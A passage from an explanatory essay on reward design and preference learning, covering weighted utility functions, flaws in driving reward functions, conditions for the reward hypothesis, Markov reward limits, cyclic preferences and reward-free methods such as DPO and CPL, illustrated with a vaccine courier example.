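Each numbered U measures how well the plan satisfies one goal, and U_R scores the plan's effect on resources such as fuel and money. The weights, k, set how these terms trade off against each other. For each goal, Haddawy and Hanks separate how much the plan achieves from when it achieves it.

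Their main example is a warehouse that can receive up to 10 tons of tomatoes an hour from 8 a.m. to midnight. The owner doesn't care when tomatoes arrive during the morning. After noon their value falls steadily, and after midnight they are worthless. The owner also considers full deliveries throughout the morning exactly as good as full deliveries throughout the rest of the day. If i counts the hours since 8 a.m., the weights are

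1/10 for i = 0 to 4 (8 a.m. to noon)

(17 − i)/156 for i = 5 to 16 (1 p.m. to midnight)

The morning weights and the later weights each add up to one half. A full load adds 0.1 to the utility at 9 a.m., about 0.045 at 6 p.m. and about 0.006 at midnight.

The designer finds these weights by asking about gambles. Each gamble offers a probability p of full loads at every hour of the day, and otherwise no tomatoes at all. The weight for 9 a.m. is the value of p that makes the gamble exactly as good as one guaranteed load at 9 a.m. In practice, the designer asks about a few times of day and fits a curve to the answers.

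In a smaller version of the problem, Haddawy and Hanks add fuel to the utility function with a weight of 0.02 and let a planner choose trucks and roads. The planner found the best of 41 possible plans after calculating the expected utility of only 12. Keeping the parts of the utility separate helps with this kind of search. With a closed truck, for example, the valley road uses more fuel and takes longer than the mountain road, so the planner can rule it out without exact weights for fuel and lateness.

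### Where the sum breaks down

The weighted sum assumes additive independence, which means that someone's preferences between gambles depend only on the chances of each feature, not on which features occur together.

The courier's preferences fail this test. Consider two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. The first delivers either a vaccine in one hour or papers in five, and the second delivers either a vaccine in five hours or papers in one. Both give a 50% chance of a vaccine and a 50% chance of a one-hour delivery, so any sum of a score for speed and a score for contents must rate them equally. But with the utilities used earlier, the first gamble is worth (1 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99 and the second (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.80.

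Haddawy and Hanks also offer a version that makes a weaker assumption, mutual utility independence, and adds terms that multiply the features together. Speed can then matter more for one parcel than for another. But the ranking of gambles over delivery results must still be the same for every parcel, and the courier's ranking changes because the slow plan is better for the papers and the fast plan is better for the vaccine. The raincoat example violates the assumption more plainly, because the preference reverses even without a gamble.

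The remedy is to choose different features. Suppose the warehouse wants only 100 tons of tomatoes. The value of a delivery at 7 p.m. then depends on how much has already arrived, which violates additive independence. Haddawy and Hanks replace "tons delivered this hour" with "tons delivered this hour that don't take the total above 100", so the values can be added again. The courier's designers could similarly replace "hours taken" with "hours a vaccine spends in the van" and "hours papers spend in the van", each with its own weight.

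A designer can write context-dependent value by hand if they anticipate the dependence and build it into a feature. If the value of speed also depended on the weather and on whether the clinic was open, the designer might have to consider eight combinations instead of two. Haddawy and Hanks regard checking for such interactions as a crucial part of building the model, and accept that whether the assumptions are reasonable is a matter of judgement.

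### How well people do it

Research on self-driving cars gives some evidence of how well people write objectives with many parts. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list eight things a driving objective should account for, including progress, fuel, the law and passenger comfort. They reviewed 19 papers on training driving agents by reinforcement learning and examined 10 of them closely, usually after asking the authors for missing details.

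One of their tests compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. The comparison could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the trip that ended in a crash a higher score.

Another test is to calculate how often a car can crash before the reward function favours staying parked. For example, if arriving is worth 100, crashing −50 and staying parked 0, driving has the higher expected score whenever the chance of arriving is above one in three. Knox and colleagues calculated this threshold for nine reward functions, converted it into kilometres per collision and compared it with accident statistics. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

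These were research projects, and one of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. A low collision penalty can also be justified because a heavy one can teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

The reward functions in at least 13 of the 19 papers scored ways of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as results. These habits are sensible on most roads but not in every context. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

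All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their reward functions by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, watched what the agent did, and adjusted the weights or features until they were satisfied. This catches blatant mistakes, but the resulting reward function may work only with the learning algorithm and training length used during the adjustments. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines this practice and identifies two problems, overfitting of this kind and rewards that fail to specify the intended task.

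A reward function can also fit its designer's test cases and fail elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The agent should plan cautiously in unfamiliar situations, such as a new type of terrain. The paper's experiments suggest that this reduces harmful side effects, though it means no longer treating the written objective as definitive.

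### Writing the features and learning the weights

Trial and error requires running the agent, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) describes a method that avoids this. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a short list of measurable features as code. For a pandemic, these might be the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then makes up trajectories by picking a total for each feature, and asks for judgements between pairs that differ in at most two features. These judgements determine each feature's weight.

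Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared this with asking a language model, Google's Gemini 3, to write the whole reward function from a description of what the stakeholder wanted. They tested both approaches on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two target objectives for each. They measured how closely the new reward function's ranking of 500 trajectories matched the target's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

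For an insulin objective that put health risks first, direct prompting scored 0.27 with a realistic description and did no better, at 0.21, with a very detailed description from a model that had seen the target's code. When a language model instead used the same descriptions to judge the made-up trajectories, the scores were 0.85 and 0.84. This approach had little room to improve on direct prompting for a traffic objective that only maximised average speed, where direct prompting scored 0.94 and 1.00. For a traffic objective that balanced speed against safe distances, neither approach scored above 0.3 from a description.

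The results suggest that a good description of an objective is often not enough to get the trade-offs right, and that comparisons can help even before any agent has acted. Some mistakes can therefore be caught before training starts. The experiments don't yet show that people can make these comparisons, because every judgement came from the target objective or from a language model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge made-up trajectories that may be physically impossible.

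The method also produces a weighted sum, so it has the same problem as the courier example. If "hours taken" and "contains a vaccine" are separate features, it can't learn that speed matters more for vaccines, no matter how many comparisons it gets. It needs a feature such as "hours a vaccine spends in the van", which one of the language models has to propose.

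## Can every set of preferences be written as a reward?

"Without a reward" can mean that nobody fitted a reward model, which is true of the planner STRIPS and of a chatbot trained with direct preference optimisation. It can also mean that no reward function, learned or written by hand, could express what the user wants. Neither implies the other. A dispatcher whose preferences are simple enough to write as a reward function may still train the courier directly on comparisons. Engineers can also fit a reward model to preferences that no reward function expresses, though the model will get some of them wrong.

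The strong claim contradicts Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to which every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

### Four conditions

Poole and Mackworth's six conditions on rankings of lotteries are a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are usually listed as four.

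Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. It allows someone to like an apple and a banana equally, but it rules out having no view, as when someone finds justice and mercy impossible to compare.

Transitivity rules out preferences that go in a cycle.

Independence means that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, whatever the coin's bias. Preferences that set a limit on an average violate this, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a dispatcher wants the most valuable deliveries possible, as long as average fuel use is at most 10 litres. A van plan worth 0.6 that uses 10 litres then ranks above one worth 1 that uses 14. Now suppose a fair coin decides between a van plan and a bicycle delivery that is worth 0.5 and uses no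 fuel. Average fuel use falls to 5 litres with the first van plan and 7 with the second, both within the limit, so the toss with the second plan ranks higher, by 0.75 to 0.55.

Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It rules out outcomes so bad that an agent would refuse any chance of them, however small.

Preferences that meet all four conditions have a utility function over whole trajectories, and turning that into a reward is easy. The reward for each step is the change it makes to the utility of everything so far:

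r(step, history) = u(history with the step added) − u(history)

These changes add up to the utility of the whole trajectory. So if a reward can depend on the full history, the four conditions are enough for the reward hypothesis to hold.

### Optimal policies without a reward

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies what happens when some of the conditions fail, using a model called the Direct Preference Process. The model has a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions, a fixed number of steps and an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. It has a ranking of lotteries over complete trajectories in place of a reward. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can arise, no other policy leads to a better lottery.

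If the ranking meets all four conditions, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward that can depend on the history. But Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that completeness, transitivity and consistency are enough to guarantee an optimal policy that never needs to randomise, even without continuity. Consistency is a weaker version of independence, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third one may turn a preference into a tie but can never reverse it.

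The proof works backwards. For each history with one step left, we choose the action that leads to the best lottery, then do the same with two steps left, and so on back to the start. Consistency ensures that improving what happens on one branch never makes the whole lottery worse. Without it, an action can look bad from the start of a trip and good halfway through, so that no policy is best at both points.

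Their main example is an unacceptable risk. For the courier, let this be injuring a pedestrian. Safe outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1, and a plan's score is

expected utility, if the risk of injury is zero

−e^risk, if the risk is above zero

| Plan | Risk of injury | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver in 1 hour | 0 | 1 |
| Deliver in 5 hours | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver in 1 hour | 0.001 | −1.001 |
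| Deliver in 1 hour | 0.1 | −1.105 |
| Deliver in 5 hours | 0.1 | −1.105 |
| Certain injury | 1 | −2.718 |

Continuity fails because no gamble between a safe one-hour delivery and a certain injury is exactly as good as a safe five-hour delivery. The gamble scores 1 with no chance of injury and below −1 with any chance, so it never matches the five-hour delivery's score of 0.6. Independence fails too, because adding a 10% risk of injury to both deliveries turns a clear preference for the faster one into a tie. But no preference reverses, so an optimal policy exists.

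The scores in the table aren't expected utilities, because a gamble's score is not the average of its outcomes' scores. No sum of rewards can reproduce the ranking.

This would be a poor objective for a real van. Every drive carries some risk, so the courier would stay at the depot. If it had to drive, it would minimise the risk and ignore the delivery time.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) fixes the second problem by giving up continuity but keeping full independence. Each plan gets two numbers, and the planner compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. The first is minus the risk of injury, and the second is expected utility, with an injury counted as 0. The two plans with a 10% risk now score (−0.1, 0.9) and (−0.1, 0.54), so the planner chooses the faster one. The goal-first, cost-second rule has the same structure, so in general it can't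 be written as a single reward either.

Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such strict priorities may be uncommon and a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. Suppose the risks of any two available plans are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. A penalty of more than 1,000 for an injury then gives the same ranking as the two numbers. That penalty could give the wrong ranking if someone adds a plan whose risk differs from another's by only 0.0001. The strong claim can therefore hold for a ranking of all possible lotteries without holding for the few plans the courier has.

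### Rewards that depend on one step

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step and not on the history. For this, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must meet a fifth condition. Putting the same step in front of two trajectories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a discount factor that depends only on that step:

u(step, then A) − u(step, then B) = γ(step) × [u(A) − u(B)]

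The courier's preferences fail this test if the record of an hour on the road omits what is in the van. Let A be a prompt delivery of a vaccine and B a prompt delivery of papers, each worth 1. With an extra hour on the road beforehand, they are worth 0.9 and 0.995. The left side is −0.095 and the right side is γ × 0, so no discount factor makes them equal. If the record includes the parcel, the extra hour is a different step in each case, and its reward can be −0.1 for the vaccine and −0.005 for the papers.

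In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task in terms of behaviour, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position.

Suppose a van stops once at a depot and once at a clinic, and must turn left at one and right at the other, but it doesn't matter which. Let the rewards be a for left and b for right at the depot, and c for left and d for right at the clinic. The two acceptable policies score a + d and b + c, and the two unacceptable ones score a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards makes both acceptable policies outscore both unacceptable ones.

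Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. Random sets may not be a good guide to what users want, but the paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists.

The same limit applies to more familiar preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. For example, it can't rank policies by their worst score on any objective, except in trivial cases. They also show that no Markov reward is equivalent to the standard formulas for risk aversion across all trajectories. Those formulas might favour a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing. Whether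 a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already won, which a Markov reward doesn't track.

### Adding a clock

The state can include a record of the past, and a deadline is the simplest example of why it might need to. Suppose a vaccine is worth 1 if it arrives within four hours and nothing after that. If the state is only the van's location, each hour on the road subtracts c and the handover adds R, then a delivery after t hours scores R − ct. Deliveries after one hour and four hours should score the same, so c must be 0, but then a delivery after five hours scores the same too. Discounting R for each hour of travel has the same problem.

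If the state also includes the hours elapsed, the reward for a handover can be 1 up to hour four and 0 afterwards, while still depending only on the current step.

With a clock, the courier can also act differently in the same place depending on the time. Suppose it reaches a junction where the main road always takes three hours. A shortcut takes one hour, but 30% of the time it is blocked and the vaccine spoils. If the courier arrives after one hour of travel, the main road scores 1 and the shortcut scores 0.7. If it arrives after two hours, the main road scores 0 and the shortcut still scores 0.7.

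Other kinds of memory solve some of the earlier problems. The van can record its last turn, the agent on the grid its first direction, and the gambler its winnings so far. But memory only helps with the fifth condition. A limit on average fuel use still violates independence, because whether it is met depends on what might have happened on other trips as well as what happened on this one.

### Preferences that go in circles

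Memory doesn't help with cycles either. Suppose three dispatchers rank a fast plan, a cheap plan and a reliable plan. Ann's order is fast, cheap, reliable. Ben's is cheap, reliable, fast, and Cara's is reliable, fast, cheap. Each order is consistent, but the group prefers fast to cheap, cheap to reliable and reliable to fast, each by two votes to one. No reward function can match these group preferences, because the fast plan would have to score higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula, that preferences can come from a reward model exactly when they are transitive.

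If engineers fit a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives all three plans the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance of choosing either plan in a pair, when the true chance for the preferred plan is 67%. In practice, noise in the data will put one plan slightly ahead, and a policy trained on the scores may then choose it almost every time.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose seeking instead a policy that no other policy beats on average. In game theory, this is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy to win the rater's vote. Each of the dispatchers' three plans loses to another by two votes to one, so the answer is to choose each plan a third of the time. Against the fast plan, this mixture ties when it also picks fast, wins a third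 of the votes when it picks cheap and wins two thirds when it picks reliable, for an average of one half. It also averages one half against each of the other two plans. A policy that no other beats on average always exists if the agent may randomise.

Still, whichever plan the courier draws, two out of three dispatchers would have preferred the same alternative. Votes also don't measure how strongly anyone prefers a plan, which matters most when results are uncertain. According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), an unbeaten policy also has the highest expected utility if a utility function exists and each action has only one possible result. When results are uncertain, the two can differ. For example, a steady plan might always be worth 0.6, while a risky one is worth 0.65 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. If raters always pick the better result, the risky plan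 wins 60% of the comparisons, but its expected utility is only 0.39.

It is also debatable whether an agent should act on cyclic preferences. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can be cyclic, and a single person with cyclic preferences may have made a mistake. It is harder to call the dispatchers' cycle a mistake, since no individual dispatcher has made one.

### What a richer state costs

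A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that most practical preferences are transitive, allow some trade-offs, and fit a Markov reward once the state records enough. This seems largely right, but recording enough can require many more states. Rob's world has 64 states. Adding a clock that counts minutes up to a four-hour deadline, with one extra value for "late", raises the number to 15,488. Recording the whole history requires far more, since five possible actions at each of 20 steps give about 95 trillion sequences of actions alone.

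Designers can record a short summary instead, but they have to know what to include. A clock is an obvious choice for a deadline, while the need to record the parcel's contents in the state is less obvious.

The resulting reward may also work in only one environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible as a reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. In any one environment, a designer can write this as a reward by identifying every state from which the agent can return and penalising the rest. For the courier, the designer would have to check every street in the city, and closing one bridge could change which streets allow a return.

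## How can preferences be learned without a reward model, and what does that cost?

Even when a reward function could express what users want, engineers don't have to fit one. The usual two-stage method fits one and works well. With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues trained agents that nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. They used 5,500 comparisons for Atari games, with more mixed results, and 900 to teach an agent to do a backflip.

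The drawback of a two-stage system is its number of parts. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* that such a system for controlling a robot can contain up to four neural networks: the reward model, one or two networks that predict long-run reward, and the policy. Errors in the reward model spread to the other networks.

Several newer methods learn preferences without a reward model. Most rely on the fact that, under certain assumptions, a reward function can be recovered from the probabilities of its best policy. Training can therefore adjust the policy until the reward it implies fits the preference comparisons.

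### From a reward to a policy and back

The best-known of these methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for language models. It starts from the same objective as the two-stage method, expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref:

maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

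Here β is the strength of the penalty, written τ earlier, and the KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to its reward. To check that nothing does better, we can solve this equation for r(y) and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

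β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part is fixed. The KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

Suppose the courier's only decision is whether to cross the river by bridge or tunnel, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. The bridge has a reward of 1, the tunnel has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The bridge then gets a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and the tunnel a weight of 0.5, so Z is 4.19 and the best policy takes the bridge 88% of the time.

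DPO runs this calculation backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

For the bridge this is 0.28 + 0.72 = 1, and for the tunnel it is −0.72 + 0.72 = 0, which recovers the rewards from the policy's probabilities.

Z is the awkward part, because calculating it means adding up a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 ten-word answers. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and two responses to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels. If w is the response a rater preferred and l is the one they rejected, the predicted chance of that choice is

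P = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The policy is now the only unknown, so engineers can train it by minimising −log P over the comparisons, as they would train a reward model.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the preferred response's log-ratio to +2 and lowered the rejected one's to −1. The preferred response is now 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected one is 0.37 times as likely. Then d is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, P is 0.574 and the loss is 0.554. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, P was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

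Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of 1 − P. The weight is 0.426 here and shrinks as the policy favors the preferred response more strongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause a language model to degenerate.

### The implicit reward

The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's implicit reward for a response. Anyone with both policies can calculate it, so a DPO-trained policy can also score responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent in this form. The two can differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not the response, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

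DPO therefore does not train a separate reward network, but it still assumes that some reward function explains people's choices. Circular preferences, like those of the three dispatchers, are as much a problem for DPO as for a reward model.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though in the first case both responses have become less likely. The missing probability must have gone to other responses, possibly ones that nobody compared.

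DPO did better than two-stage training in early tests. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won 61% of the time, against 57% for a policy trained in two stages. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and the two-stage policy 26%. When people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. These margins are modest, and the models are small by today's standards, but DPO needed neither a reward model nor new text from the policy during training.

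### Decisions with many steps

DPO treats a chatbot's whole answer as a single choice, but a courier makes many choices, and the result of each may depend on chance. According to *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), DPO's formula for the best policy holds only if the agent makes a single choice or the results of its actions don't depend on chance.

For example, suppose a dispatcher compares two trips on which the courier took the shortcut. On one trip the road was clear and the vaccine arrived in time, but on the other the road was blocked and the vaccine spoiled. The courier made the same choice both times, so both trips have the same log-ratio, and DPO predicts the dispatcher will pick each half the time. Most dispatchers would surely pick the delivery that worked. Training can't fix the prediction, because the policy controls how often the courier takes the shortcut but not how often the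 road is clear.

Short clips cause a different problem. If actions have certain results, the total reward in a clip is

sum of β log(π/π_ref) over its steps + V(start) − V(end)

where V is the best score the agent can still achieve from a situation, after paying the KL penalty. If both clips are complete deliveries from the same depot, the V terms drop out, because the starts match and there is nothing left to earn at the end. They don't drop out for clips from the middle of two different trips, and the log-ratios for the steps in those clips don't reveal them.

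Trajectories of unequal length are a problem for reward models too, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose one reward function gives the courier −1 for every hour on the road and another gives +1. The first makes the courier finish quickly and the second makes it drive forever. But comparing two clips of equal length can't distinguish the functions, because their totals differ by the same amount on both clips and so they predict the same choice. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, which also avoids this problem.

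### Judging decisions rather than results

Both reward models and DPO usually assume that people compare total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Let V* be the best expected score from a situation, and let Q* be the expected score from taking a particular action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

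regret of a clip = sum of (V* − Q*) over its steps

For the courier that reaches the junction after one hour, taking the shortcut has a regret of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, even if the road turns out to be clear. After two hours, the shortcut is the better choice, so taking it has no regret, even if the road is blocked and the vaccine spoils.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between total reward and regret with two clips of a fast-moving car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes an almost certain crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the second includes any damage, but the second has lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

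Regret also solves both problems with longer tasks. When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret accounts for where it starts and ends, which removes the V terms that the policy's probabilities couldn't supply. When results are uncertain, the clear and blocked shortcuts have equal regret, so a 50% prediction is now correct, provided that raters ignore luck.

There is a theoretical argument for asking raters to judge the agent's decision rather than its result. Suppose the agent can play safe for 0 or take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A rater who reliably picks the better result ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the agent should play safe when the prize is 9 and gamble when it is 11, and a rater who judged the decision would give different answers in the two cases. Knox and colleagues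 prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best policies, while comparisons based on total reward sometimes don't.

In one study, people hired online compared clips of a delivery agent moving around a grid. The agent gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for running into a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed its score by smaller amounts. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. Reward functions learned on the assumption that people compare regret also tended to produce better policies.

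This is fairly good evidence for tasks where the result of each action is certain, as it was throughout the experiment. It doesn't show whether people forgive a shortcut that turns out badly through bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their instructions. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, but a dispatcher who doesn't know which roads are closed may not be able to.

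### Learning a policy from regret

Knox and colleagues still learned a reward function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove it. Their method, CPL for short, uses a common variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent also gets a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its choices random. In that variant, the best policy's probabilities reveal the regret of each action:

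regret of an action = −α log π*(action | situation)

If the best policy always takes an action, the action has no regret, and the less often it takes an action, the higher the regret. Replacing regret with this expression gives each clip a score

S = sum of γ^t × α log π(action at step t | situation at step t)

where γ is the discount factor. The chance of preferring one clip to another is again a logistic function of the difference between their scores. As with DPO, the policy is the only unknown.

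This example uses α = 1 and no discounting. If the policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.4. If it gives those in the other clip 0.5 and 0.2, their product is 0.1. The predicted chance of preferring the first clip is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

CPL distinguishes −1 an hour from +1 an hour, because adding a constant to every action's score would mean the probabilities no longer added up to 1. Clips of unequal length are still hard to compare, because every uncertain choice lowers a clip's score and longer clips contain more of them. Hejna and colleagues used clips of 64 steps in their main experiments. They also show that DPO is the special case of CPL in which each clip is a single action and both clips start from the same situation.

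With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions missing from the data. Halving both products in the example, to 0.2 and 0.05, leaves the prediction at 0.8. To discourage such policies, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the prediction is 0.56 for the original policy and 0.47 after the halving. The lower prediction gives a higher loss, so the policy is now penalised for making the actions in the data less likely.

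CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks against a two-stage method that learned from the same fixed data. When the agents received exact positions, CPL did better on most of the tasks. When they received images, CPL did better on four of the six tasks if the data contained many comparisons per clip, and about as well as the two-stage method if it contained few. CPL trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the two-stage method. However, the preference labels came from a skilled agent's estimates of regret rather than from people, which suits CPL's assumption that preferences reflect regret.

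Results with human labels were mixed. CPL scored higher than the two-stage method on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot (109 to 89) but lower on one from a walking robot (48 to 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the rater for the walking robot followed preset rules rather than judging regret. CPL also requires the rater's discount factor, which they concede would be hard to communicate in practice.

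### Three other ways to avoid a reward model

Hejna and Sadigh keep reinforcement learning but drop the reward network. Their method, inverse preference learning, trains a network to predict Q, the long-run score from taking an action. The reward for a step is then Q minus the discounted value of the situation that follows. For example, with no discounting, an hour's drive that has a Q of 0.9 and leads to a situation worth 1 has a reward of −0.1. The method puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q to fit the comparisons, while a standard algorithm improves the policy. When there is only one step, the method reduces to DPO.

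An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, don't assign rewards to steps. They use 100 to 500 human comparisons per task to train a network that predicts which of two whole clips a person would prefer. This network labels many more pairs, and training then moves the policy's actions closer to those in the preferred clips than to those in the rejected ones. Their method matched or beat two-stage methods on the tasks they tried, but it still relies on learned predictions that can be wrong. Without a correction, the network sometimes predicted a strong preference between two almost identical clips.

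Zhang and Ying also avoid the logistic formula. Their algorithm runs the policy and a slightly altered copy, then asks a rater which batch of runs went better. After several votes, it moves the policy towards the copy if the copy won and away from it if it lost. The algorithm assumes only that a batch with a higher average score is more likely to win. The method works when results are uncertain because each batch includes both lucky and unlucky runs. But every small update needs new runs and votes, which would be slow with a real van and a human dispatcher.

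| Method | What training produces | What raters compare | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Reward model, then policy | Total reward | Yes |
| DPO | Policy | Reward of a whole response | No |
| CPL | Policy | Regret | No |
| Inverse preference learning | Q network and policy | Total reward | Yes |
| An and colleagues | Judge of clips, then policy | Whole clips, with no reward per step | No |
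| Zhang and Ying | Policy | Average score of a batch | Yes |

### Implicit rewards and rewording

Even if every language model already contains an implicit reward model, a separate one tends to be better at ranking responses it hasn't seen. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigate why by comparing the two kinds using the same starting models, data and loss. The separate kind computes a score from the language model's internal representation of a whole response, while the implicit kind uses the probabilities of the exact words.

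In one test, researchers trained separate reward models and implicit ones to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models weren't just confused by the new wording. They nearly always preferred the response that disagreed.

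This happens because the probabilities of all possible first words add up to one, so training that makes "yes" more likely must make other openings, including "certainly", less likely. A separate reward model has no such constraint, so it can raise the scores of both answers together if their internal representations are similar, as they usually are for answers with similar meanings.

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern, though much less extreme, in six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. After training on general chat, separate reward models usually did better than implicit rewards on new chat responses and on paraphrases or French and Spanish translations of them. On maths and code, which were new domains, the implicit rewards did as well or better. So their weakness is mainly sensitivity to wording, rather than a general failure on unfamiliar material.

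They also tested a different explanation, that implicit rewards do badly because the model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more than the separate model's 98.0%, but it produced no correct routes when asked to generate them.

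A route can have a high implicit reward and still be improbable, because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how high it is. With β = 0.1, increasing a correct route's implicit reward by 1 multiplies its probability by e^10, or about 22,000. If the original probability was one in a trillion, it becomes about one in 45 million, so the model will still almost never produce the route.

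The experiment makes implicit rewards look better for judging options, but it also suggests that a courier agent trained with DPO may rank routes almost perfectly and still never drive a good one.

### Better rankings, worse answers

He, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Ultra-DPO* that a similar gap develops during ordinary training. They trained a language model with DPO on a public set of human comparisons. As the model moved away from the reference policy, its implicit reward kept getting better at predicting choices it hadn't trained on, but the rate at which its answers beat the reference policy's peaked and then fell.

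The proposed explanation is that DPO learns only from a fixed set of responses. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones people compared, so the comparisons are a poor guide to whether the new answers are good. An engineer who watched only the held-out accuracy would keep training long after the answers had started to get worse.

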